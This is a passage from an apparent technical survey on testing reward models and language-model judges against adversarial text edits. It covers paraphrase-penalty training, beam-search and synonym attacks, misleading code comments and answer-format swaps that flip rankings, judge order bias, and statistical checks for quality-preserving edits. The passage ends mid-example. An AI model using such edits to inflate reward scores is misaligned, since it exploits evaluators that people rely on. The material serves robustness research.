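Developers can also use paraphrases to train a reward model. Wu and colleagues started with HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with human ratings, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response. Their reward model learns to predict the human rating $s$, with an added penalty if it scores a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently:

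$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Wu and colleagues set the weight α to 10 in most experiments. Suppose the human rating is 3, and the model gives the response 3.4 and its paraphrase 2.4. The first term is 0.16 and the penalty is 10, so the loss depends far more on the difference between the two scores than on the error in the first one. For comparison, they also trained a model that treats each paraphrase as another response with the same human rating. This replaces the penalty with $(r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2$, which is 0.36 in this example.

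A small calculation shows the side effect. Suppose the model's score is $w f$, where $f$ is a feature of the wording with mean 0 and variance 1, and the human rating is $f$ plus unrelated noise. If paraphrasing changes $f$ by an amount whose mean square is $d^2$, the loss is smallest at

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\alpha d^2}.$$

Without the penalty, $w$ is 1. With α at 10 and $d^2$ at 0.1, it is 0.5. The model gives the feature half as much weight because paraphrasing changes it, even though the feature predicts what people prefer. This is an improvement if the feature correlates with preference only by accident in the data. But if the feature is good writing and the rewriter improves the writing, the penalty makes the model reward good writing less.

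### What a smaller accuracy drop consists of

Wu and colleagues again measured robustness by the drop in accuracy on reWordBench. The penalty reduced the mean drop from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat prompts, and from 16.6 to 8.7 points on Chat Hard, where the responses differ subtly.

The drop can shrink in two ways. Accuracy on transformed pairs can rise, or accuracy on the original pairs can fall. If $A$ is accuracy on the originals and $T$ is accuracy on the transformed pairs, the reduction in the drop is

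$$(A_{\text{standard}}-A_{\text{penalty}})+(T_{\text{penalty}}-T_{\text{standard}}).$$

The next table splits each improvement into these two parts. Arrows go from the standard model to the one trained with the penalty, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Prompts | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop in points | Reduction from lower original accuracy | Reduction from higher transformed accuracy |
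|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

A smaller drop in accuracy from the original to the transformed pairs does not by itself show that a reward model has improved, since one that guessed at random would have no drop. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, but 3.1 of those came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Chat Hard, lower accuracy on the original pairs accounted for more than half of the reduction. On Safety, the model became less accurate on both sets of pairs, and the drop shrank because accuracy fell further on the originals.

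Wu and colleagues recognise that robustness is worthless in a poor model, and they measure quality by transformed accuracy. They consider original accuracy unreliable because shortcuts can inflate it. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, for example, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a box and the rejected response always puts it under a heading. Losing accuracy that came from such a shortcut would not matter. But Reasoning, the category with this known shortcut, had the smallest fall in original accuracy, so shortcuts are a less convincing explanation for the larger falls in Chat Hard and Safety. Wu and colleagues attribute the Safety result to a lack of safety examples in HelpSteer2.

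Transformed accuracy rises by 4.3 points on Chat, 3.6 on Chat Hard and 3.2 on Reasoning, but falls by 2.2 on Safety. These gains are worthwhile but much less dramatic than a drop cut in half. The model trained with paraphrases as extra data gained only 2.5 points on Chat, 0.5 on Chat Hard and 1.1 on Reasoning, and lost 2.7 on Safety, so the penalty itself evidently helps.

The gains extended well beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop under all other transformations went from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop under paraphrasing, the change the model had trained on, barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. This may be because the test also paraphrases the prompt, which the training did not, or because rewriting sometimes removes the subtle fault that separates the two responses, in which case no amount of training should preserve the ranking. On Reasoning, the drop under paraphrasing rose from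 4.9 to 5.5 points, but this result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's description excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing.

### Evidence from best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection tests the penalty without transforming any text. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare the two selections. They also fine-tuned a language model on each reward model's selections and compared the results. The reward model trained with the penalty won consistently, in up to 59% of comparisons.

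Language models used as judges often favour longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were 58% and 57% for the two sets of best-of-n prompts, and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. The judge also wrote the training paraphrases, so it could share some preferences with the reward model. Still, this is the best evidence for the method, because a reward model cannot win these comparisons merely by doing worse on the original pairs.

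Jeung and colleagues try a different version of the same idea, penalising the variance of a model's scores across many paraphrases of one task description. In their hardest setting, this cut the share of videos with contradictory verdicts from 20.0% to 5.7% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Much of that gain probably came from training on robot videos rather than from the penalty, since RR-4B, a reward model of the same size that other researchers trained on such videos, was already at 8.6%.

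Srivastava and colleagues labelled a response and its paraphrase as a tie and trained the reward model to give each a 50% chance of winning. They got better results on RewardBench by pairing two existing responses with an unrelated prompt and labelling those as a tie. Neither response answers the prompt, so the model learns to ignore their differences in style. This method also avoids rewriting the responses, which can change their quality.

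### Searched edits against a paraphrase-trained model

Tamber and colleagues judged paraphrase training much less favourably. They added a penalty on the squared score difference to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, then attacked the rejected responses with the same beam search as before. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the mean number of steps in brackets.

| Reward model | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps |
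|---|---|---|---|
| Without paraphrase training | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |
| With paraphrase training | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) |

The attacks targeted 300 responses, so the differences in success rate amount to two, four and two responses. The attacks did take longer, however. Excluding failures, which count as 512 steps, the mean rose from about 68 to 98 steps for string edits, from 73 to 93 for gradient-guided swaps and from 45 to 55 for masked-language-model swaps. Stronger paraphrase training did not help further. String edits succeeded 86.3% of the time at half the penalty weight and 92.3% at twice the weight.

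Training on string edits worked far better against such edits than training on paraphrases did, reducing the edits' success rate to 67.0% at medium strength and 29.7% at high strength. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrasing out of their combined training recipe.

Both verdicts can be correct, because a fixed transformation and a search measure different things. Suppose that training halves the typical size of the random shifts described earlier. A gap of two standard deviations then becomes a gap of four, and the chance that one fixed change flips the ranking falls from 2.3% to about 0.003%. But an attacker who draws 131,000 variants, roughly the limit in this beam search, still succeeds about 98% of the time. A real search builds on its best results so far instead of drawing variants at random, and it can use kinds of edit that the paraphrases never included. Wu and colleagues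 expected attacks tailored to a model to do more damage than their fixed transformations.

The two studies also differ in many details of training and testing, any of which could contribute to the different results.

| | Study with fixed transformations | Study with searched edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main training loss | Squared error against human ratings | Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs |
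| Weight of the paraphrase penalty | 10 | About 0.001 |
| Training data | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 and a Skywork preference collection |
| Rewriter | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Gemma-3-27B, told to preserve errors |
| Test pairs | RewardBench, including pairs the model ranks wrongly | 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that every model ranks correctly |
| Text changed in the test | Usually both responses and the prompt | Rejected response only |
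| Measure | Fall in accuracy | Any success within 512 steps |

The weights are not directly comparable, because the first model predicts ratings on a fixed scale and the second can spread its scores over any range. But the effects on ordinary accuracy also suggest that the second study's penalty was effectively weaker. It lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.6 points, from 63.3% to 62.7%, while the first study's penalty of 10 lowered accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Tamber and colleagues chose the middle of their three weights because it gave the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs. The three weights span only a factor of four, and a much heavier penalty might have slowed the search more. Neither study ran the other's test, so it is unknown how the model trained with a weight of 10 would fare against 512 steps of searched edits.

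## Checking whether permitted edits leave quality unchanged

An edit can stay within the edit budget and pass the meaning filter but still make a response better or worse, so testers also need to check quality directly.

### Same meaning, different quality

An edit can preserve a response's meaning and still change its tone, grammar, clarity, formatting or fit to the prompt. Only some changes of each kind should affect the score. The examples in the table are invented.

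| Property | Edit a reward model should notice | Edit it should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | In a hospital's letter to a family, "died overnight" becomes "croaked overnight" | "Died overnight" becomes "died during the night" |
| Grammar | "Sharks live in the ocean" becomes "Sharks lives in the ocean" | "The team is" becomes "the team are" for British readers |
| Clarity | "Take one tablet every eight hours" becomes "An eight-hour interval should separate successive single-tablet doses" | "Take one tablet" becomes "take a tablet" |
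| Formatting | Ten numbered steps of a recipe become one paragraph | "1." becomes "1)" throughout |
| Fit to the prompt | Asked for one word, "Paris" becomes "The capital of France is Paris" | "Paris" becomes "Paris." |

A perfect check of meaning would accept all ten edits. A reward model that lowers its score for the five in the middle column is working properly, but a test that required equal scores would count those five lower scores as failures. Banning whole kinds of edit would not solve this, because every row also has a harmless one. The check also has to include the prompt. In the last row, the longer answer about Paris is worse only because the user asked for one word, which nobody could tell from the two answers alone.

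### Running programs and comparing answers

For code and mathematics, a computer can check part of the quality exactly. The tester runs the same tests on the original and edited programs and requires the same result on every test. The tester also does this for the rejected response, because an edit that accidentally fixes its bug may make it as good as the chosen one. For a mathematics problem, the tester compares the final answers before and after the edit.

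Wu and colleagues designed several of the reWordBench transformations so that such a check should always pass. One of their examples asks for a Python function that keeps only the integers in a list. The chosen response does so. The rejected response builds the filtered list but then returns the original one. They change pairs like this in four ways, and mathematics pairs in a fifth:

- **Minification.** A tool shortens variable names and removes spaces, so the chosen response becomes `return[A for A in values if isinstance(A,int)]`.
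- **Same comment.** Every line of both responses gets the comment "# bad".
- **Misleading comments.** Lines of the chosen response get "# bad" and lines of the rejected response get "# good".
- **Appended code.** Each response is followed by the code of the other one, which never runs because it comes after a return statement.
- **Swapped formats.** In mathematics, the correct answer moves from a box to a heading, and the wrong answer moves from a heading to a box.

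The table gives the accuracy of four reward models before and after each change. The last of them is a generative model.

| Change | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Self-taught-evaluator, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minification | 96% to 88% | 93% to 91% | 80% to 62% | 98% to 96% |
| Same comment | 96% to 90% | 93% to 93% | 80% to 60% | 98% to 94% |
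| Misleading comments | 96% to 10% | 93% to 22% | 80% to 39% | 98% to 63% |
| Appended code | 96% to 47% | 93% to 15% | 80% to 49% | 98% to 81% |
| Swapped formats | 93% to 80% | 95% to 73% | 91% to 71% | 84% to 79% |

Swapping the answer formats is the clearest example of an edit that leaves quality unchanged, because the correct answers stay correct and neither format is better than the other. The swap lowered the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy from just above 95% to 73%, so the model had evidently learned to favour boxed answers. Not every model had, since InternLM2-20B-Reward's accuracy rose from 94% to 95%.

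The misleading comments lower quality slightly, because a correct line labelled "# bad" would puzzle a reader. But a working program with odd comments is still a better answer than a broken one, so a model that flips its preference is making a real mistake. For most models, the clutter from added comments explains little of the fall in accuracy. With "# bad" on both responses, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 90% accuracy, compared with 10% when the labels differed.

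The appended code comes after a return statement and never runs, so Wu and colleagues reason that it cannot change the program. Running the tests is still worthwhile because such code can sometimes break a function. Suppose the chosen response is `return sum(values)` and the appended code begins with `sum = 0`. Python treats a name as local to a function if it is assigned anywhere in that function, even on a line that never runs. The name `sum` then refers to a local variable with no value, and the first line crashes. A lower reward for the edited response would therefore be correct.

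Exact checks measure only part of quality. Minified code passes every test that the original passed but is much harder to read, so annotators following the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines would rate it lower. Minification is therefore a fair test of whether a reward model still ranks a working program above a broken one, but not of whether the model's score stays the same. Tests also cover only some inputs and usually don't measure speed or memory use.

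Comparing only final answers can miss flaws in the reasoning. One edit in *Reward Under Attack* adds an unjustified assumption to a worked solution, that two numbers are both greater than 20, and then continues the original calculation. This makes the solution worse, but the final answer can stay the same, so a comparison of answers would accept the edit. Edits of this type lowered the average score by 0.78 for one process reward model and by only 0.15 for the other. Someone who checked only final answers would mistake the second model's lower sensitivity to these flaws for greater robustness.

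### Three judges of the same edits

No exact check exists for advice, essays or most chat, so testers ask people or language models which text is better. Bukharin and colleagues used both people and language models to judge edits made by TextFooler, the synonym attack. The attack started from a language model's response, generated many edited versions (the paper gives both 50 and 100 per prompt) and kept the one that most increased the reward model's score.

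The attack succeeds if the reward model scores the edited text higher than the original but the judge prefers the original. The table gives the success rates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% (5.6) | 56% (4.4) | 2% (1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% (4.9) | 27% (3.9) | 1% (0.9) |
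| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% (5.2) | 38% (4.3) | 2% (1.2) |

Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which attack had produced a response. They could answer that the two responses were of similar quality. The language models judged responses to 128 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the same response won both times. The criterion requires a strict preference, so ties and verdicts that change with the order count against the attack.

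Chance cannot explain the differences between judges. For the Skywork model, the 95% interval is about 9% to 31% for the human rate and about 47% to 65% for DeepSeek-R1's rate. Llama 405B's rate is far below both. A paper could report that synonym swaps fool this reward model more than half the time if it used only DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, or almost never if it used only Llama 405B.

These rates are also easy to misread, because an attack succeeds only when the edit makes the response worse and the reward model's score doesn't reflect the damage. If every replacement were a perfect synonym, the two texts would be equally good and the success rate would be zero, however much the scores changed. Assuming that the search nearly always found an edit that raised the score, the human column is roughly the share of selected edits that made the response worse, between one in eight and one in five.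 That share is plausible, since few of the replacements Chiang and Lee examined were true synonyms. Morris and colleagues also found that half of TextFooler's edits to classifier inputs increased the number of grammatical errors an automatic checker detected.

The other edits may not be harmless, because an attack can fail when the judge rates the texts equal, prefers the edited one, or changes its verdict when their order is switched. Llama 405B's 2% could come from any mixture of these outcomes. To check whether edits preserve quality, testers should report each outcome separately.

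The ranking of reward models varies less between judges than the success rates do. Both the human annotators and DeepSeek-R1 found the most successes against the Skywork model and the fewest against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, though the human rates are too close to establish an order. A single judge may therefore be enough to compare reward models on the same edits, even when its success rates mean little on their own.

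### Why model judges disagree about small edits

The order of the texts matters most when they are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare summaries of similar length for 200 science articles. When the judge had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models, judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

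Because a response must win in both orders, this instability lowers the success rate. If a judge reverses its verdict on 53% of pairs, the success rate cannot exceed 47%. The effect may be stronger when comparing an edited response with its original, since the two are usually more alike than two independent summaries. This could account for part of Llama 405B's low rates.

Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. When Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal", individual judges did so in 0% to 26% of their verdicts on the same summaries. The option did not reliably make verdicts more consistent, because many judges called a tie with the summaries in one order and picked a winner with the order reversed. Agreement between judges was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.29 and 0.52, although the judges ranked the summarising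 models similarly overall.

Telling a judge to ignore superficial differences makes it less biased by them, but can also make it miss real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels and citations. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Stricter instructions removed the unwanted preference, but they also affected judgments on another set of 100 pairs, in which both answers were correct but one left out a step of the supporting argument. Two human annotators agreed in 91 of these cases that the complete answer was better. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time and otherwise nearly always called a tie. The second-strictest instructions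 reduced Claude's rate to 71.5%.

In *Reward Under Attack*, GPT-4o checks that a reworded solution has the same operations and conclusion and that only the surface language has changed. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, GPT-5 mini marked 9 of 400 paraphrases as potentially invalid. Both automatic checks are for meaning. A judge told to accept surface changes will probably accept a clumsier sentence too, so a low rejection rate is weak evidence that the edits left quality unchanged.

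### A rating procedure

A tester can avoid many of these problems with a small human study, and then use its results to decide whether a model judge is good enough for the remaining edits.

1. Draw a random sample of the edits that the attack finally produced, whatever they did to the score.
2. Show raters the prompt and both responses in random order, without revealing which one the attack edited.
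3. Ask which response is the better answer to the prompt, and include "same quality" as an answer.
4. Mix in unedited controls, in which the two responses are identical.
5. Mix in damaged controls, in which someone has deliberately made one response worse, for example by changing a number, dropping a step or writing a clumsy sentence.
6. Decide in advance how to combine several raters' answers and how many controls a rater must get right.

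The hand review in *Reward Under Attack* covers only pairs whose score moved by more than 0.5, and drops those with a faulty edit. This is a sensible way to find bad edits quickly, but it misses those that moved the score less. Removing only the faulty edits that caused large score changes makes the reward model look more stable under edits meant to be harmless. The review also leaves in edits that were meant to do damage but didn't, if the score barely moved, so the model's correct score is counted as a blind spot.

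The wording in step 3 separates judging quality from detecting edits. Morris and colleagues showed people a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences and asked which were computer-altered. People were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler's edits, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader can notice an odd word and still find the text just as good, so asking whether text was altered cannot replace asking about its quality. Hiding which text is edited also matters, because raters who know may look for faults.

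The controls show how far to trust the raters' answers. If raters pick a winner in 10% of identical pairs, a similar share of their preferences on edited pairs may be guesses. The damaged controls measure how often raters miss a real difference. A rater reading two 300-word responses can easily miss one changed digit and mark them "same quality". If raters catch 30 of 50 damaged responses, the tester should give them more time or highlight the words that differ. The damage has to be about as subtle as the attack's, because raters who spot a ruined paragraph may still overlook a wrong digit.

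Zhao and colleagues give model judges a similar set of controls, including identical answers, equivalent answers, wrong answers and slightly weakened ones. Their results show why such controls are needed to interpret a tie, which is correct for equivalent answers and reasonable where people also cannot decide, but a failure where people see a clear difference. A judge that always answered "same quality" would get every unedited control right and fail only on the damaged ones.

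### Showing that two texts are equally good

If raters find no significant difference between the edited responses and the originals, the two may still differ in quality, because a small study can miss a real difference. To support a claim of equal quality, the tester has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the true difference is smaller.

Let $b$ be the share of $n$ pairs in which the edited response is better and $w$ the share in which it is worse. The difference is $d=b-w$, and its standard error is about

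$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+w-d^2}{n}}.$$

An equivalence test at the 5% level passes if the whole 90% confidence interval, $d \pm 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The 90% interval corresponds to a 5% level because the test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

If the edited response is better in 5 of 50 pairs, worse in 5 and the same in 40, then $d$ is 0 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2/50}$, or 6.3 percentage points. The interval runs from −10.4 to +10.4 points, so the test fails with a margin of 10 points even though the ratings are balanced. With the same proportions in 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points and the test passes easily. The table adds a second set of invented ratings, in which the edits lower quality somewhat.

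| Edited response better, same, worse | Pairs | Difference, with 90% interval | Ordinary test at the 5% level | Equivalence within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 50 | 0 (−10.4 to +10.4) | No difference found | Not shown |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 400 | 0 (−3.7 to +3.7) | No difference found | Shown |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | 50 | −10 (−22.5 to +2.5) | No difference found | Not shown |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | 400 | −10 (−14.4 to −5.6) | Edited responses worse | Not shown |

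With 50 pairs, the ordinary test finds no difference in quality for either harmless edits or edits that worsen twice as many responses as they improve. A tester who treated this result as proof of equal quality would accept both kinds of edit. With 400 pairs, the test distinguishes them.

The same problem arises when auditing a reward model. Zang and colleagues fail a model only if its drop in predicted preference is statistically significant, so a model can pass either because it is robust or because the audit used too few pairs to detect a drop. To show robustness, the test would have to reject the hypothesis that the drop is at least as large as the margin.

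Average quality can also stay the same when some edits make responses worse. In the first two rows of the table, a tenth of the edits do so, and improvements from other edits cancel them out. If the test requires every edited chosen response to be as good as before, the relevant figure is the share that got worse. For 5 out of 50, a 95% interval for that share runs from about 4% to 21%, and for 40 out of 400, from about 7% to 13%. Even if raters find no worse responses among 50, the 95% upper limit on the true share is 5.8%. If they find none among 400, the limit is 0.75%.

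The sample size in these calculations is the number of pairs. If eight people rate the same 50 pairs, the 400 ratings make the judgment of each pair more reliable, but the sample still contains only 50 edits.

The tester should set the margin before seeing the ratings and base it on the size of the effect under study. A margin of 10 points is reasonable if an attack reverses 80% of rankings, but if the attack reverses only 12%, quality loss within the margin could account for most of the result.

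## How loose constraints overstate brittleness

When a loose constraint lets through edits that make a response worse, the test counts correct drops in score as failures. Even a small share of these edits can greatly inflate the measured brittleness, because they flip rankings far more often than harmless edits.

### A few bad edits can cause most of the flips

In an invented example, a tester makes one random edit to the chosen response in each of 1,000 preference pairs. In 100 of those pairs, the edit damages the response so much that the rejected one is now better.

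| Edits | Number | Flips | Are the flips mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 100 | 80 (80%) | No |
| Harmless | 900 | 45 (5%) | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 125 (12.5%) | Only 45 of them |

A tester who trusted the constraint would report that 12.5% of harmless edits flip the ranking, when the true figure is 5%. Of the flips the tester counted, 64% are not errors.

The test also penalises good reward models. A model that flipped 95 of the damaged pairs instead of 80 would be more accurate, but its reported flip rate would rise to 14%. Flipping only 40 of them would lower the rate to 8.5%, even though the model would be less accurate.

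### Search selects the filter's mistakes

Suppose an attack tries 50 independent candidates for each response, and each candidate has a 10% chance of being damaging. The chance that at least one is damaging is $1-0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%. If the attack keeps the candidate that lowers the score most, it will usually keep a damaging one, because a reasonable reward model lowers the score most for real damage.

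We can then learn very little about the reward model from the attack success rate. The next table compares two hypothetical models that both flip on 80% of damaging edits, but one flips on harmless edits ten times as often as the other.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless edits that flip the ranking | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pairs with at least one flip in 50 candidates | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Pairs with at least one flip from a harmless candidate | 90% | 20% |

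A study would report the middle row and conclude that the models are equally brittle. In practice, candidates for the same response resemble each other, so the rates would rise more slowly with the number of tries, but the bias would remain.

Attacks on text classifiers select edits in the same way. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-replacement attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. All four attacks tended to choose replacements with low similarity to the original word, which human raters were least likely to accept as preserving the meaning. The search thus favours edits near the filter's threshold, where the filter is most often wrong.

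Hauser and colleagues showed raters 100 substitutions from each attack, with the surrounding words. Raters at least "somewhat" agreed that the meaning was preserved for 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. Most attacks change several words, and one bad substitution can make the whole text invalid. If each substitution is acceptable with probability $v$, a text with $i$ of them is valid with probability $v^i$. For TextFooler, this gives 24% for one substitution, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. After averaging over the number of words changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

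Those estimates assume that good and bad substitutions are mixed at random. If the good ones cluster in certain texts, the share of valid attacks could be several times higher, but most successful attacks would still be invalid.

Tighter constraints remove many of these successes. When Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to PWWS, its success rate against a news classifier fell from 65% to 16%. Morris and colleagues set stricter thresholds for TextFooler, which cut its success rate by more than 70 points. They also tested two search methods under loose and strict constraints on the same film-review sentences. Changing the search method moved the success rate by less than 4 points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80.

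### Which edits the raters should see

In the first example, 90% of the permitted edits are harmless, but only 36% of the flips come from harmless edits, and that share could be far lower after a search. A tester who checked a random sample of permitted edits would miss this and might conclude that the filter works. To correct a success rate, raters have to judge the edits that counted as successes. This is especially important for attacks with no meaning filter, such as the Vanilla Attack of Shen and colleagues.

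*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) defines a "real" attack success rate, which counts an attack as successful only if the classifier's label changes and human readers accept that the meaning is the same.

The share of valid successes has to be measured for the attack under test, because it varies widely between attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults labelled the sentiment of texts from nine attacks. They labelled 72% of the attacked texts correctly overall, but only 50% to 60% for two of the attacks, little better than guessing. They labelled only 89% of the unedited texts correctly, so some of the errors on attacked texts would have happened without any edit.

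### Near-ties

A ranking can also flip when an edit does no damage, because the two scores were almost equal. Bukharin and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge of quality. The target model and the gold model can rank two similar responses in opposite orders by chance, and the researchers' ordinary criterion counts this as a success.

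They therefore added a stricter criterion. The target model must score the attacked response above the average for its prompt, and the gold model must score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. On test prompts, TextFooler's success rate fell from 18.8% to zero, while the language model they had trained as an attacker stayed at 100%. A few synonym swaps can hardly make an ordinary response that bad, so the zero does not prove that TextFooler found no errors. The stricter criterion suits attacks that write bad responses from scratch, but tests with small edits need a different control.

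One option is to split the results by the original score gap. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that two closely ranked systems swap places. If the leader is ahead by $d$, and editing shifts its score by $\delta$ and the other's by $\delta'$, the chance is

$$\Pr(\delta' - \delta > d).$$

The same formula works for a preference pair. Suppose the shifts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5.

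| Original score gap | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.2% |

The same reward model would look brittle on a dataset where the scores in each pair are close and robust on one where they are far apart. Fewer rankings flip if an edit moves both scores in the same direction. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that scores correct tables about 0.2 higher than incorrect ones on average. Renaming columns lowered the score of correct tables by 0.018 and affected incorrect tables similarly. Across all the edits tested, ranking accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

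Random rankings would give an accuracy of 50%, so an accuracy well below that points to a systematic error rather than chance. Wu and colleagues found several such cases, including the reward model whose accuracy fell to 10% when they added misleading comments to code.

Discarding close pairs altogether would go too far, because a narrow gap in score does not always mean a narrow gap in quality. If people strongly prefer the chosen response, a reward model that scores both responses almost equally already has a weakness, and a flip is still a mistake. It is better to report results separately for each band of score gaps, or to add a stricter result beside the main one. In their tests of robot reward models, Jeung and colleagues add a stricter result that counts a contradiction only if the same video gets both the lowest and the highest possible score.

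### Flips without any edit

A reward model that outputs a number gives almost the same number each time it scores the same response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, rescored responses with three reward models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. This implies a typical difference of at most about 0.03 standard deviations, so only pairs with extremely close scores could change order.

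Training is much less repeatable. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a small reward model with the same settings, the new version ordered 15% to 19% of pairs differently. If an edit flips mainly these pairs, their rankings were probably arbitrary before the edit.

Generative reward models and language-model judges can return different verdicts on identical text. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a 56% flip rate for GPT-4.1-mini on one reasoning question at temperature 1.

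All of Gemini's flips also came from roughly one item in eight, and its flip rate on those items was about 40%. Rescoring the unedited pairs once would flip about 5% of all verdicts, but an attack that tried 50 versions of each pair would almost certainly get a flip on each unstable item, or about 12% of the total, even if the edits had no effect. The tester should rescore each unedited pair as many times as the attack scores edited versions of it. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats for ordinary evaluations.

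In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much this baseline can change a conclusion. They had language models score travel plans for groups, then rescore each plan five times unchanged and 55 times with its wording or order changed. The table gives the score variance for medium-quality plans for groups of eight.

| Judge | Unchanged text | Reworded or reordered text |
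|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Nearly all the variance for DeepSeek-V4-Flash appears even when the text stays the same. Without the middle column, both judges would seem sensitive to presentation.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's verdict on a noisy text with its verdict on the clean text, so that differences between judges aren't mistaken for effects of the noise. But a single clean verdict can't show how often the judge's verdict would change on a second reading of the same text, so repeated readings are still necessary.

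### Random edits of the same size

Random edits show how many flips a tester would get without a search. Chan and colleagues used them as a control for their gradient-guided attack on language models, with random tokens in the same positions. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's continuation differed from its original continuation by 0.25 under the attack and 0.18 under random replacement, where 0 means identical. At 30%, the differences were 0.64 and 0.57, so most of the disruption at both levels needed no search.

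Inserting random tokens is a poor control for an attack on a reward model, because it often turns a sentence into nonsense that deserves a lower score. The control should instead be a random selection from the edits that the constraint permits. If an attack replaces four words with near-synonyms that pass a filter, the control should replace four words with randomly chosen near-synonyms that pass the same filter.

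A control should make as many edits as the attack used, which may be far below the attack's budget. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) applies this rule to attacks with a limit on total change, setting the comparison attack's budget to the size of each successful perturbation. This covers only successful attacks, so measuring a success rate for the whole dataset also requires controls for the failed attacks, matched to the number of edits in their final texts.

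Matched controls also work well when results are split by score gap. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changes the mix of questions in a benchmark and measures how much more often closely ranked models swap places than they do under matched random changes. For models within 5 percentage points of each other, the excess was 5.2 to 19.1 points on four benchmarks and close to zero on a fifth.

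### A worked correction

In this invented example, an attack edits the chosen response in each of 400 pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. The model outputs a number, so scoring the same response again gives the same result.

1. **Raw flip rate.** The attack flips 240 pairs, or 60%.
2. **Matched random edits.** Random permitted edits of the same size flip 48 pairs, or 12%.
3. **Score gaps.** The tester splits both results by the original gap, as in the table below.
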